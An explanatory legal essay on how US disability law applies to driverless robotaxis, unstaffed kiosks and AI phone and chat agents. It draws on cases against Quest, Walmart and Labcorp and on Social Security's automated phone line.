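The alleged wrongs that come from company policy could continue without drivers. A robotaxi company could still charge a blind rider for dog hair or answer a serious complaint with a small credit. It would owe a front seat to someone like Elizabeth Lawrence, a rider in the Uber complaint who needed the legroom because her prosthetic limb doesn't bend. Whether such a rider got one would depend on the company's seating rules and the design of its cars.

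A robotaxi company would have fewer defences than Uber, since it can't blame independent drivers. A pattern of discrimination might also be easier to prove. The test is whether discrimination is "the regular rather than the unusual practice", and because cars in one fleet run much the same software, a fault that strands one deafblind passenger will probably strand others.

Without a driver, the duty to help with a folded wheelchair becomes harder to perform. In a taxi, a woman who can stand for a moment but can't walk moves from her wheelchair to the seat, and the driver folds the wheelchair and puts it in the boot. In a robotaxi, her wheelchair stays on the pavement if she gets in first, and she can't get from the boot to her seat if she loads it first. Some people can pull a light wheelchair in across their laps, but that takes strength and a suitable frame.

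Waymo's plan partly addresses this by letting people with other mobility needs book the human-driven wheelchair-accessible vans in the few cities where Waymo offers them. Elsewhere, a company could send a worker to load the wheelchair, but someone would also have to unload it at the other end. If each visit cost an invented $20, the trip would cost the company an extra $40 that it couldn't charge to the passenger. A taxi with a driver would probably be cheaper. Powered hoists for private cars can lift a wheelchair into the boot, but someone has to stand there and attach the chair.

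The Justice Department reads the taxi rule's ban on "refusing" to help broadly. Its Uber complaint describes a duty to provide equal service, including help with stowing mobility devices "when needed". That reading would weaken a company's argument that an empty car refuses nobody. Lyft's policy, adopted under its 2020 settlement, excuses drivers who are "physically unable" to help, but the exception is for individual drivers, and Lyft can send another one. A company with only driverless cars that cited this policy would be using it to excuse its whole fleet.

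### What a remote agent can and can't do

Waymo's Remote Assistance team advises the car, for example on getting round an obstruction. Passengers instead deal with Rider Support, which works at all hours and typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds. Its agents can see the state of the trip, speak through the car and call an ambulance, so they can do much of what a driver did by talking and watching. A passenger whose speech is hard to understand may prefer Rider Support to a driver because she can type her messages.

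Remote agents can't push a wheelchair, fasten a belt or offer an arm. They also can't guide a blind passenger through a hospital entrance, because they lose sight of her once she leaves the cameras' view. A passenger with a cognitive disability may not realise that she needs help or remember how to ask for it.

Agents could also intervene when they shouldn't. Under Waymo's plan, an agent who observes potentially criminal behaviour by a rider will end the trip and call 911, and Waymo may close the rider's account. Federal rules require equal service even when a disabled person's "appearance or involuntary behavior" may offend or annoy others. An agent watching a small video image could mistake involuntary movements or shouting for drunkenness or vandalism. Transport operators must train staff to treat disabled passengers properly, and this duty presumably covers agents who see them only on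 a screen.

Waymo records every contact with Rider Support and sorts the records by type, including requests for extra time at pickup. It could use these records to measure how often disabled passengers needed a person at the car and how long they waited for one, but its plan includes no such figures.

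## What must a kiosk do for a customer who cannot see, hear or reach it?

A US business must give disabled customers effective access to whatever it offers through a kiosk. But outside banks, ticket machines and airports, hardly any federal rules specify how a business's kiosk must work. Courts have let businesses rely on staff to help customers instead of making the kiosk itself accessible, if the help is quick and reliable. None of the leading cases concerned a site with no staff.

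### Why a kiosk is harder than a website

A blind person visiting a shop's website uses her own screen reader, software on her phone or computer that reads the screen aloud. The shop only has to write its pages so that the software can read them. She can't install a screen reader on a kiosk, because the business owns the machine and locks it, so the kiosk must already have everything she needs to use it.

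LFLegal's *Kiosk Accessibility* (2018), a survey of cases that its author has kept updating, describes the minimum a kiosk must provide. A blind customer needs audio output and a way to enter information without seeing the screen. A deaf customer needs captions on any video, and a wheelchair user needs controls within reach. Under the ADA's design standards, an unobstructed reach generally ranges from 15 to 48 inches above the floor.

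A blind customer needs to hear the kiosk through headphones or a handset, because a loudspeaker would let everyone in the queue hear her date of birth. She must also be able to change the volume, repeat a prompt and find out how to start the speech, usually from a Braille label. Many customers also need physical keys because they can't find buttons on a flat screen by touch. Deaf customers can use most touchscreens as they are, but they can't use a help button that only opens a voice call.

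The parts that make a kiosk usable by blind customers are fairly ordinary. The main US lawsuit was against the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics over its check-in kiosks. These were iPads, which come with a screen reader. The supplier of their cases sold a version with an opening for headphones, but Quest bought the one without it. Its rival Labcorp also chose an inaccessible model when an accessible one was available, according to *LabCorp v. Davis*, a case summary by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

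### Which machines have rules

| Machines | Source of the rule | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Bank machines and fare machines | ADA design standards of 2010 | Speech, and controls that customers can identify by touch |
| Airport kiosks | Transportation Department rule of 2013 | Accessible machines for at least 25% of the kiosks in each location |
| Kiosks of health and social services that take federal health money | Health department rule of 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act | Equal access to services offered through kiosks, with no technical specification |
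| Kiosks in shops, restaurants and other businesses | General duties of the ADA | Effective communication, with no technical specification |

The US Department of Transportation's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Air Travel* explains why the department required 25% of kiosks to be accessible. Manufacturers said that making only some kiosks accessible would not save much on development, but airlines still wanted to buy fewer accessible ones. The department accepted 25% on condition that disabled passengers get priority at the accessible kiosks, although it had earlier worried that priority could stigmatise those passengers.

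The percentage applies to each cluster of machines, not to the airport as a whole. A group of five kiosks near a ticket counter must include two accessible ones, and a kiosk standing alone must be accessible. An accessible kiosk must also offer every function that the others in its group offer, so one that only prints boarding passes does not comply if the others also let customers change seats.

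No kiosk on sale met all the requirements when the department wrote the rule, so it gave the industry three years before new installations had to comply. Some airlines missed that deadline, according to LFLegal, and in 2017 the department announced a settlement with Alaska Airlines, Virgin America and Spirit. Airlines and airports had ten years to make 25% of kiosks accessible at every location, and that deadline has also passed.

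The health department's rule matters most for clinics. As issued in May 2024, it bars organisations that receive the department's funding from excluding disabled people from services they provide through kiosks. A clinic can comply by providing an accessible kiosk or another way to get the same service, such as a staffed desk.

The Access Board has twice tried to write a general standard for kiosks. LFLegal's *New regulations for kiosks and self-service transaction machines* (2022) describes a first notice in 2010, which the Board set aside to work on another rule, and a second in September 2022. The Board sent a draft to the White House budget office on 24 May 2024. On 29 January 2025, nine days into the new administration, the office's website listed the draft as withdrawn.

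The draft would have covered payment terminals, self-checkouts and check-in kiosks. The U.S. Access Board lists no kiosk rule in its plans for 2026 and 2027, which mainly cover adult changing tables at airports and its own procedures. It has also shelved its proposed guidelines for electric vehicle chargers, which often have no attendant either.

Kiosk makers still want to talk to the Board. Keefner (2026), who runs their trade association, announced a meeting for 15 September 2026 on practical guidelines, including voice interfaces and accessible payment. A voluntary guideline would not be binding, but a court might treat it as evidence of what is feasible.

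### Blind patients at Quest Diagnostics

Quest takes blood and urine samples at more than 2,000 US centres, and in 2016 it began replacing the paper sign-in sheets there with tablets on posts. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2023) records that Quest made sure wheelchair users could reach the screens and people with canes could detect the posts. But the kiosks had no speech or tactile markings, and their help button was on the touchscreen.

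Julian Vargas, who is blind, visited a centre in Sherman Oaks, California, in June 2019 and found no one in the waiting room. He felt his way to a check-in window and called "hello" several times. After 10 to 15 minutes a phlebotomist, a worker who draws blood, came out and directed him to the kiosk, which he told her he couldn't use. She dealt with another patient, returned about five minutes later to take his details, and asked him to wait again.

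Quest argued that its phlebotomists were the aid the law required. Judge Dolly Gee disagreed, because they came into the waiting room only between patients and a blind patient had no way to tell them he was there. As a Quest manager had explained in a 2017 email, "you can't leave a needle in someone's arm". Blind patients generally testified that help came fairly soon, and some had good experiences. The judge still found a violation, because Quest had designed a system that let sighted patients join the queue almost at once but made blind patients wait for someone to notice them.

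During the lawsuit, Quest added a three-finger swipe for blind patients that makes the kiosk read out a patient number and alert the staff. When the plaintiffs' investigator tried it in 2021, some kiosks didn't respond and others checked him in silently. Staff could also switch the alert off.

Judge Gee ordered Quest to make reasonable efforts to get the swipe working wherever the kiosk was the main way to check in, and to keep the alert on. Waiting rooms had to play spoken instructions at least every five minutes. Staff had to learn not to ask for personal details in front of other patients. Vargas received $4,000 under California law.

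She did not order Quest to add a screen reader, headphones and keys, partly because Quest needed the kiosks' single data port for a camera that scans insurance cards, and partly because the law accepts human readers as an aid. She also worried that Quest would have to rebuild its kiosks twice, once to comply with her order and again to comply with a federal rule then in preparation. That rule was withdrawn 16 months later, which removed this last reason. Quest never pleaded that the changes were too expensive. The plaintiffs' expert had suggested a keypad with a headphone socket that cost $309.75, so one for each of 2,000 centres would cost about $620,000 before installation and software.

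Both sides appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the whole judgment in *Vargas v. Quest Diagnostics Clinical Laboratories, Inc.* (2025). It agreed that a "reliable method of quickly and easily summoning a phlebotomist" would satisfy the ADA. The plaintiffs had not challenged the finding that the law doesn't require kiosks that blind people can use alone, so the court did not decide that question. The ruling is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent.

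### Blind shoppers at Walmart

In 2017 Cynthia Morales and Linwood Boyd, who have visual impairments, used a self-checkout at a Walmart in Maryland with an employee's help. When they finished, the machine announced "don't forget your cash", though they had not asked for any. The employee had used the cash-back feature to steal $40. Walmart refunded the money and dismissed the employee. The following year another shopper, Melissa Sheeder, struggled to scan her items, and an employee cancelled her transaction and sent her to a cashier.

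They sued with the National Federation of the Blind, asking for speech, a headphone jack and tactile controls on self-checkouts nationwide. Walmart won without a trial in October 2021. In its *Memorandum Opinion*, the US District Court for the District of Maryland rejected the claim about the machines' design because the federal standard for bank machines expressly excludes other transaction machines. On the communication claim, the court held that the employees Walmart assigned to its self-checkouts were "qualified readers" and that Walmart could choose which aid to provide.

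The court saw little privacy to protect, because shoppers can see what is in each other's trolleys. Customers could enter their card PINs on a tactile keypad. The plaintiffs also relied on staff to help them move around the store, and their own expert accepted that they would need some help at the checkout even if Walmart made every change she recommended.

This reasoning is weakest on independence, which an aid must protect as well as privacy. The court said the law does not guarantee disabled customers an "identical result", but the theft shows one practical benefit of independence. Morales and Boyd learned of the theft because the machine spoke, and they might have been able to stop it if the machine had spoken every prompt.

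### When is a nearby employee good enough?

The two rulings had different results, but both allow a business to use staff in place of an accessible machine if the staff are actually available. Walmart assigned employees to the self-checkouts, while Quest's employees were usually behind a closed door with another patient. A business's staffing plan is therefore important evidence. A former Quest phlebotomist testified that the company set quotas and rewarded staff for seeing more patients per hour, which would discourage them from leaving a patient to check the waiting room.

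The length of a delay seems to matter less than its cause. Vargas returned in 2021 and used the three-finger swipe. The kiosk's estimated wait was three minutes, but he waited about 17. Judge Gee found no violation because Vargas had joined the queue and there was no evidence that the extra delay was related to his blindness. She also cited an earlier case in which a wait of less than 16 minutes for help with a wheelchair lift was not discrimination. A business can therefore expect some tolerance for an occasional slow response, but much less for a system that makes disabled customers wait every time.

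Privacy is harder to judge. In October 2026 a federal court in California ruled on postal voting, where blind voters can mark the ballot at home with their own screen readers but must print, sign and return it on paper. *Federal Court Rules California Vote-by-Mail Program Discriminates Against Class of Voters* (Maccarone, 2026), written for one of the organisations that brought the case, reports that the court rejected the state's argument that voters could choose someone to help them. The court reasoned that choosing to have a helper is different from being unable to vote without one.

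That ruling rests partly on California's constitutional guarantee of a secret vote, so it does not automatically extend to kiosks. Checking in at a clinic needs less privacy than voting but more than buying groceries. The phlebotomist will learn why the patient has come, but the other people in the waiting room shouldn't. Judge Gee's order to keep personal questions out of the waiting room protects the patient's privacy if the clinic has somewhere private to ask them.

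The Ninth Circuit also took privacy seriously in Vargas's separate case against Labcorp. In a 2024 ruling that Labcorp (2024) reproduced for the Supreme Court, it found that he could neither hold his place in the queue nor change his account details privately, as sighted patients could. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Labcorp replied that many blind patients preferred to check in at the front desk. Some probably do, which is a good reason to keep the desk open, but it doesn't show that the others got equal service.

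The courts also distinguish between kiosks that customers have to use and optional ones. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the court in the Quest case ruled in 2022 that a kiosk need not be independently accessible at a centre where it is not the main way to check in. The plaintiffs were no longer disputing this point.

### What businesses have agreed to

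Businesses that settle have often promised more than the courts have ordered. After a blind patient in Minnesota sued over check-in kiosks at MinuteClinic, the clinics inside CVS pharmacies, CVS agreed to remove the kiosks over 18 months. Any replacement must work for blind people without sacrificing their privacy or independence (LFLegal, 2024).

In January 2026, a court approved Home Depot's settlement over payment terminals that give cash back. According to Open Class Actions, a claims-news site, the company will equip at least one of these terminals in each US store with spoken prompts and tactile or comparable input. The settlement does not include cash payments to customers.

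The Container Store agreed to put at least one working accessible kiosk in each store after blind shoppers in Massachusetts complained that they couldn't use its touchscreens to join or use the loyalty scheme. Levine (2026), in *Container Store Accessibility Settlement*, puts the total payment at $780,000, of which up to $495,000 is for the lawyers. Each shopper can claim $75 per purchase from a fund of $230,000. After estimated administration costs, the fund can pay the full $75 for about 2,900 purchases over 15 years. A court in Boston was due to consider final approval on 29 October 2026.

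One accessible machine per store makes sense where staff can direct customers to it and help them another way when it breaks. In a shop with no staff, a blind customer would have to find the right machine alone and would have no alternative if it broke. Making every machine accessible would avoid both problems.

The Container Store's customers can get money because they sued under state law. Such claims are worth much more as class actions, but help from staff can make a class action harder to bring. In the Quest case, the courts refused to let blind Californians claim damages as a group, partly because some patients had probably found an employee ready to help and suffered no harm. The Ninth Circuit allowed a class action for damages against Labcorp. The Supreme Court took up the Labcorp case to decide whether a class can include uninjured people, but dismissed it in June 2025 because, as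 Howe explained on SCOTUSblog, it did not really present that question.

At an unstaffed site, every blind customer faces the same silent screen with nobody to help. This would make it easier to show that they all suffered the same harm, so a company that removes its staff may increase its risk of class actions.

### A blind patient at an unstaffed clinic

Suppose a company runs a small walk-in clinic with no employees on site. A patient checks in by entering her name, date of birth, insurer and symptoms on a touchscreen. The screen then gives her a place in the queue and unlocks a booth where a doctor appears by video. A blind woman with a painful rash arrives at nine in the evening. The screen has no speech and no keys she can feel, and two other people are waiting.

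She can't rely on the bank machine standard, for the same reason the Walmart plaintiffs lost. If the company takes federal health money, the 2024 rule forbids it to exclude her but doesn't specify how to make the kiosk accessible. Her best claim is that the company failed in its duty to communicate effectively with her. In *Julian Vargas and American Council of the Blind v. Quest Diagnostics*, the Justice Department told the court in 2021 that this duty covers services offered through kiosks. It also argued that the rule letting shops decide whether to stock accessible goods doesn't apply, because a kiosk provides a service.

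Her claim is stronger than Vargas's was, because an employee eventually checked him in, whereas she can't see a doctor at all.

| What the company offers | How it works for her | Probably enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A staffed clinic across town | She has to travel while others are seen here | No, if a remote helper could check her in |
| Help from another patient | A stranger learns her symptoms | No |
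| A three-finger swipe that sounds an alert on site | Nobody hears it | No |
| A remote worker who takes her details by voice | She needs to find the call button and have a private handset | Yes, if someone answers promptly |
| Check-in on her own phone | Her own screen reader works, if she has a smartphone and can find the link | Yes for her, but not as the only method |
| Speech, headphones and keys on the kiosk | She checks in alone | Yes |

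Remote help is the closest equivalent to what the court ordered at Quest. It would probably satisfy a judge who followed that ruling, since a conversation is enough to take down a name and symptoms. The customer could also ask for it as a reasonable modification of the policy that everyone must check in on the screen. The company already employs doctors who work by video, so it would struggle to argue that a phone line was an undue burden or would change the nature of its business.

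Her right to insist on a kiosk that speaks is less certain. The company would argue that it may choose the aid, and she would answer that Quest avoided this remedy because it had staff close by, a single data port and a federal rule on the way. A company buying kiosks now can choose models with a headphone socket, and no federal rule is about to make them obsolete. But a well-run remote line would probably defeat her claim unless a court gave independence more weight than the Walmart ruling did.

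If she wins under the ADA, she gets a court order and her lawyer's fees. In California she could also claim at least $4,000, because violating the ADA also violates the state's civil rights law.

A deaf man at the same clinic could check in on the screen without help, but if something went wrong he would need a text line rather than a voice call. A wheelchair user who couldn't reach the top of the screen could ask the remote worker to enter his details. If the kiosk is built in, he would also have a firmer claim than the blind woman to a change in the kiosk itself, because the ADA's design standards already limit the height of controls on built-in equipment.

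Finding the booth and showing the doctor her rash may be harder for the blind woman than checking in. A remote worker can direct her to the booth only if a camera shows where she is. If the doctor asks to see the rash, someone has to tell her where to point the camera.

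## What must an AI agent that serves the public do for disabled customers?

A company or public body that uses an AI agent to answer calls and messages still has the duties of effective communication and reasonable modification, as it does with other services without staff. If the agent can't serve a disabled customer, the organisation needs another way to do so.

In some courts, a company that does business only online can argue that Title III of the ADA doesn't cover it because it has no physical "facility". The ADA doesn't cover federal agencies, but Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act imposes similar anti-discrimination rules on them.

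### Social Security's telephone agent

The US Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to more than 70 million people, has put an AI chatbot on its national phone line. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that the bot answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 financial year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. At that rate, it dealt with about 35 million of the 68 million callers the agency served in 2025, so roughly half never spoke to an employee.

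John McGing, a former Social Security employee, reached the agency's chatbot when he called on behalf of his son. He asked an unusual question about preventing overpayments, but the bot gave stock answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He got through to a person only when the bot malfunctioned. In KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, former officials say the agency tested the technology under the previous administration and decided it wasn't ready.

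A caller with unclear speech can fare worse. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (March 2026), Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 benefits advocates at 32 organisations. One advocate said a client with a speech disability came to her office for help getting past a phone bot that couldn't recognise his speech. The researchers interviewed advocates, not callers, so the study is evidence that this happens but doesn't measure how often.

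The agency's figures don't show how often this happens either. Callers who speak to an employee can take a survey afterwards, but callers who get only automated service can't. The agency counts a call as unserved if the caller gives up while waiting for an employee, misses or never gets a callback, or hears a busy message. These categories leave out callers who hang up because the bot can't recognise what they are saying.

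The published waiting times also make reaching a person look easier than it is. In September 2025 the "average speed of answer" was 7 minutes, but that average counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited no time. Callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and those who took a callback waited about 62. An average of 7 minutes implies that about 37% of these callers stayed on hold, so the average wait across both groups was about 46 minutes. The agency has since reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the 2026 financial year, with automation handling 40% of calls (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026).

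### Callers the software can't follow

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with slurred, slow or stuttered speech than with typical speech. A voice agent may also interrupt someone who stutters because it treats a long pause as the end of a sentence.

eCFR's *Telecommunications*, part of the Title II rule for state and local governments, requires a public body that deals with applicants by phone to use text telephones or "equally effective telecommunications systems" to communicate with people who are deaf or hard of hearing or have speech impairments. Automated systems that receive and direct incoming calls must provide "effective real-time communication" for people who use communication aids, including relay services. Businesses have the same duty for their automated systems, and so do organisations that take federal health money, under a rule that CustomsMobile reproduces.

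The paragraph on automated systems protects people who use aids, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a man with cerebral palsy who talks to the agent in his own voice. It also doesn't cover outgoing calls, such as those from an agent that rings patients to confirm appointments. Where the paragraph doesn't apply, he would have to rely on the general duty of effective communication, and the company would need to offer something that works for him, such as text messages or a person who can ask him to repeat a word. He could also ask the company to modify its policy that every caller must start with the agent. He should have little trouble showing that this is reasonable if the company already has call-centre staff.

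Someone who types into a device that speaks for her is using an aid, so her claim is stronger. But a company that screens calls for synthetic voices to prevent fraud might end her call.

Relay users have the clearest protection. In a video relay call, a deaf customer signs to an interpreter, who speaks to the business (National Association of the Deaf, 2020). In a text relay call, the customer types and an operator reads the words aloud. The person speaking to a voice agent is therefore a stranger giving the customer's name and account number, with long gaps while the operator relays messages. The agent's software could flag the call as possible fraud or treat the gaps as an abandoned call.

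Either mistake would probably break the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires a public body to respond to relay calls "in the same manner that it responds to other telephone calls", and the Title III rule requires the same of businesses. An agent that uses a fraud check relay callers routinely fail isn't responding to them in the same manner, even if nobody designed the check to exclude them.

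Relay users had trouble with automated phone systems long before AI agents. In a letter written before its rule covered these systems, the Department of Justice noted a significant number of complaints from relay users about recorded menus, even though the Federal Communications Commission already had rules on them. According to the department's explanation, which Corada reproduces, the commission asked for the rule to cover automated systems, and disability advocates wanted it to name voicemail and interactive voice response. The department added a paragraph on automated systems in 2010.

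Time limits affect relay users as well as people who speak slowly or need time to find a document. An earlier version of the federal government's purchasing standards required voice menus to warn callers before time ran out and let them ask for more. The current ADA rules have no such specific requirement for phone calls, so a caller would have to argue that a system that cuts her off isn't communicating effectively, or ask for extra time as a modification.

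Human agents impose time limits too. William Weiss, a blind man in Florida who was disputing a benefit decision, says that a Social Security employee ended his call after six minutes because of a policy on call length. The excuse for such a policy is that other callers are waiting. A company would find a short limit harder to justify for a software agent, which can take many calls at once.

### Drive-through ordering

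Some fast-food chains use voice agents to take drive-through orders. A deaf driver can't use the speaker whether an employee or an agent is on the other end. He can order at the window with a note or his phone, as long as the restaurant allows it and the staff know about it. A restaurant that switches to a voice agent still has to keep that option.

A driver with unclear speech may lose more when an agent replaces the employee who takes orders. An employee could guess at a word and check the guess, whereas an agent might keep repeating the same question while cars queue behind the driver. The obvious remedy is to transfer the conversation to a kitchen employee's headset. Because that employee is only a few metres away, the restaurant would struggle to argue that this is an undue burden.

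Having staff nearby isn't enough if they don't know the driver needs them, as in the Quest case. He may be able to reach a person only by saying "speak to an employee" clearly enough for the agent to recognise it. The restaurant could avoid this by having the agent transfer him to an employee automatically after it fails to recognise an order.

Telling the driver to park and come inside would be a poor substitute, especially if he also uses a wheelchair and would have to get it out of the car. Ordering through the restaurant's app works for many deaf and speech-disabled customers, but not for those without smartphones.

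### What the web rule covers in a chat agent

The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024), a rule adopted that April, sets a technical standard for state and local governments' websites and apps. The standard is version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, published in 2018. WCAG sorts its requirements into levels A, AA and AAA, and the rule requires the first two.

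Governments with populations of 50,000 or more originally had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice moved it to 26 April 2027 and gave smaller governments and special districts until 26 April 2028. The department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) cites requests from universities and from an office that represents small businesses and small governments. It also cites a congressman's warning that generative AI couldn't reliably convert scientific and mathematical material into accessible form without human oversight. The CM Law Library Blog's *DOJ Extends Compliance Dates for Web Content & Mobile App Accessibility* (2026) reports that the department admitted it had "overestimated the capabilities" of the governments it regulates.

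The National Federation of the Blind's *Justice Department Delays Web Accessibility Requirements; Federation Calls for Immediate Reversal* (2026) objects that blind people have been waiting for a web accessibility rule since the department first proposed one in 2010. The Federation also fears that the department will weaken the rule. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) reports that the department plans to propose reconsidering parts of it.

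The Department of Health and Human Services has also delayed its matching rule for organisations it funds. The larger ones originally had to comply by 11 May 2026 (*Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability*, 2026).

The older duties under Title II still apply during the delays. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *DOJ Adopts Accessibility Requirements for State and Local Government Websites* (2024) explains that the 2024 rule doesn't override them. A blind resident who can't use a city's chat agent can therefore still complain that the city isn't communicating with her effectively, but she can't yet rely on the technical standard to prove it.

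Businesses have no equivalent rule, and the law-firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) says one is unlikely under the current administration. It says a later administration that wrote one would probably model it on WCAG 2.1 AA.

The 2024 rule still applies when a city buys its chat agent from a supplier, since it covers anything a government provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements". ADA Compliance Pros, a firm that sells compliance services, follows the text closely in arguing that none of the rule's exceptions fits a live chat window. A chat window isn't an archive or an old social media post, and the exception for third-party content doesn't cover content that a contractor posts for the government.

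Following WCAG would fix several common faults in chat windows. Some windows open only with a mouse click, so blind people who navigate by keyboard can't open them. In others, the screen reader doesn't announce new replies, so the customer doesn't know they have arrived. The table shows which problems the standard covers and which it doesn't.

| Problem for the customer | Does WCAG 2.1 AA deal with it? |
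|---|---|
| She can't open the chat with a keyboard | Yes |
| Her screen reader doesn't announce new replies | Yes |
| The chat closes while she is still typing | Mostly, since users must be able to extend or turn off most time limits |
| The replies are too complicated for her to follow | No, because the criterion on reading level is AAA |
| The agent misinterprets a short or misspelt message | No |
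| The agent wrongly refuses a modification | No |
| The agent sends her own bill as a document her screen reader can't read | Probably not, if the document is password-protected |

The last row depends on an exception for secured documents about a particular person. The resident can still ask for a copy she can read, because the general duty applies even where the technical standard doesn't.

A chat page can pass every accessibility test even when the agent fails to communicate with a disabled customer. Suppose a woman who has had a stroke and finds writing difficult types "rent help lost job" into a county's chat window, which works with her screen reader. The agent sends five paragraphs about property tax, asks whether that solved her problem, and ends the chat when she doesn't answer. The page might still pass a WCAG audit, but the county has not communicated with her effectively.

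The rule also covers only web content and mobile apps. If a county moves residents from its website to a telephone agent, the agent does not have to meet the technical standard, only the rules on phone systems and the general duties.

### Proving who you are

An agent that can change an account has to verify who is asking. Some companies compare the caller's voice with a recording or the customer's face with a photograph. A stroke or a progressive illness can change a customer's voice after she enrols, and a blind customer may not be able to line up her face with a frame on a screen without spoken directions.

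A business may check customers' identities by voice, because preventing fraud is a legitimate aim. But an identity check that only some customers can pass tends to screen out disabled people, so the business has to show that it is necessary. That would be hard for a company that also accepts a code sent to the customer's phone. The company would have a better case for refusing a weaker check on large transfers, but it would still need to offer a method that a customer who cannot pass the voice check can use.

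Sending customers to an office is a common fallback, and it can be a heavy burden for them. In 2025 Social Security introduced a security check for changes to direct deposit details. People whose requests were flagged by its automated system had to prove their identity in person. The agency estimated that this would affect about 5.8 million people. KFF Health News reports that one woman had to travel 30 minutes to an office after her bank changed its routing number and her payments stopped.

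The same trip is much harder for Elizabeth Rouse, a blind Iowan who is suing the agency over its service cuts. She can't drive, and her nearest office is 20 to 25 minutes away by car, so she depends on relatives who have to rearrange their work. FedScoop's *Lawsuit calls on SSA to release records on 'customer service breakdowns'* reports that the agency said its online identity tool for callers would be "entirely optional". Making the tool optional helps only if callers who decline it can still do their business by phone.

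### What happens when an agent wrongly says no?

Suppose a blind woman asks a hotel's AI booking agent whether she can bring her guide dog. The hotel doesn't allow pets, and the agent tells her there are no exceptions, so she books elsewhere. The ADA requires hotels to admit service animals, and the manager would have said yes.

The hotel could argue that it never refused her, because its actual policy complied with the law and the software made a mistake. She would reply that the hotel chose the agent to answer customers' questions, so the agent's answer was the hotel's. The statute helps her, because it doesn't require a disabled person to make a "futile gesture" when she has "actual notice" that a business doesn't intend to comply. Going to reception after the hotel's own agent has told her no seems to be such a gesture. The hotel's best answer is that the agent's mistake doesn't show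 that the hotel intended to break the law, and that she could have phoned the front desk.

Her position seems the stronger one, because the duties fall on the business. If a hotel receptionist turned away a guide dog, the hotel couldn't avoid liability by saying that the manager disagreed. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal took a similar view when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind American courts and didn't involve disability.

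Outside states such as California, whose own law allows damages, a disabled customer who sues a hotel over its AI agent may gain little by winning. If the hotel corrects the agent quickly, it can argue that no court order is needed. If she sues a city, she could seek damages under Title II of the ADA, but she would usually have to show deliberate indifference, meaning that the city knew its practice was likely to violate her rights and did nothing.

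Written records could make it easier to prove that an organisation knew about a problem. Social Security told its auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of callers' conversations with its automated system to find problems. An organisation that does this and keeps finding the same wrongful refusal can't easily claim that it didn't know. An agent that gives everyone the same wrong answer would also make a pattern of discrimination easier to prove, as with a fleet of cars that run the same software.

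Many requests are harder than the guide dog request because they require judgment. A man with a brain injury might ask a gym's agent to waive the rule that members cancel only through a five-step online form. The agent may have no authority to waive the rule and no instructions for handling the request. If it repeats the rule and closes the chat, the gym has in effect refused a modification without considering it. The gym would comply if the agent recorded the request, passed it to someone who could decide, and told the man when to expect an answer. He may not use the words "reasonable modification" or mention a disability law, so the agent has to recognise the request from what he says he needs.

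### Is a route to a human required?

The ADA doesn't give customers a general right to speak to a person. A business may choose its communication aids as long as they work, so a deaf customer can't insist on a human if a chat agent serves them well by text. But if the agent doesn't work for a particular customer, the business has to provide something that does, and a person is often the only alternative. For most businesses, letting customers reach a person is therefore a way to comply with the law rather than a separate requirement.

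Public bodies are closer to being required to involve a person. Under the Title II rule, a public body with 50 or more employees must name an employee to coordinate its compliance with the ADA, publish that person's contact details and have a grievance procedure. A public body also can't refuse a communication aid as too costly unless its head, or someone the head designates, considers the resources available and gives written reasons. An AI agent that turns down a request for an interpreter because of the expense bypasses that review. A city might try to designate the software to make the decision, but a judge would probably expect a person to have made it.

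The route to an employee must also be usable. When McGing pressed keys, nothing happened. Callers can't get through by saying "representative" if the agent can't understand their speech, and the system may time out before a relay user reaches the end of a long menu. Savin and colleagues recommend that Social Security let callers with communication disabilities bypass the bot and reach a traditional menu or an employee.

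In a federal lawsuit, disability organisations and several beneficiaries argue that Section 504 obliges Social Security to provide in-person and telephone service for people who can't use its online systems (American Association of People with Disabilities, *First Amended Complaint*, 2026). They blame the agency's plan to cut 7,000 jobs for long waits, closed doors and unanswered calls. Wilshawn Tiller, a disabled veteran, alleges that the automated system on his caseworker's number disconnected him after he followed its prompts. Merry Schoch, who is blind, alleges that the line went dead after she followed the prompts to request a callback. At least twenty people told Deaf Equality, one of the plaintiffs, or its partners that they had trouble getting service at local offices because there were no sign-language interpreters.

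The suit is mainly about staffing, and most of the individual plaintiffs' complaints concern long waits for employees and unhelpful answers from them. So it may not settle what the agency's AI bot must do. A judge refused an early injunction in May 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown irreparable harm, which left the Section 504 argument open. The case was still listed as ongoing in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of People with Disabilities v. Dudek*.

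The Social Security case could fail for another reason. Disability Scoop's *White House Wants To Make It Harder For People With Disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department, in a separate suit over accommodations at the White House, argues that disabled people have no right to sue federal agencies under Section 504. DREDF (2026) argued the opposite in a brief to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, citing a long line of cases that allowed such suits and adding that disabled people can't rely on the government to police its own discrimination. The trial court hearing the Social Security case must follow that appeals court. If the government won the appeal, callers whom the agency's bot can't serve would have to depend mostly on the agency's internal complaints process and on other kinds of lawsuit.

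Social Security may offer fewer human alternatives to AI agents. The agency aims to halve visits to its field offices, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026). It would be easier for the agency to defend a phone agent that some callers can't use if those callers could still visit an office.

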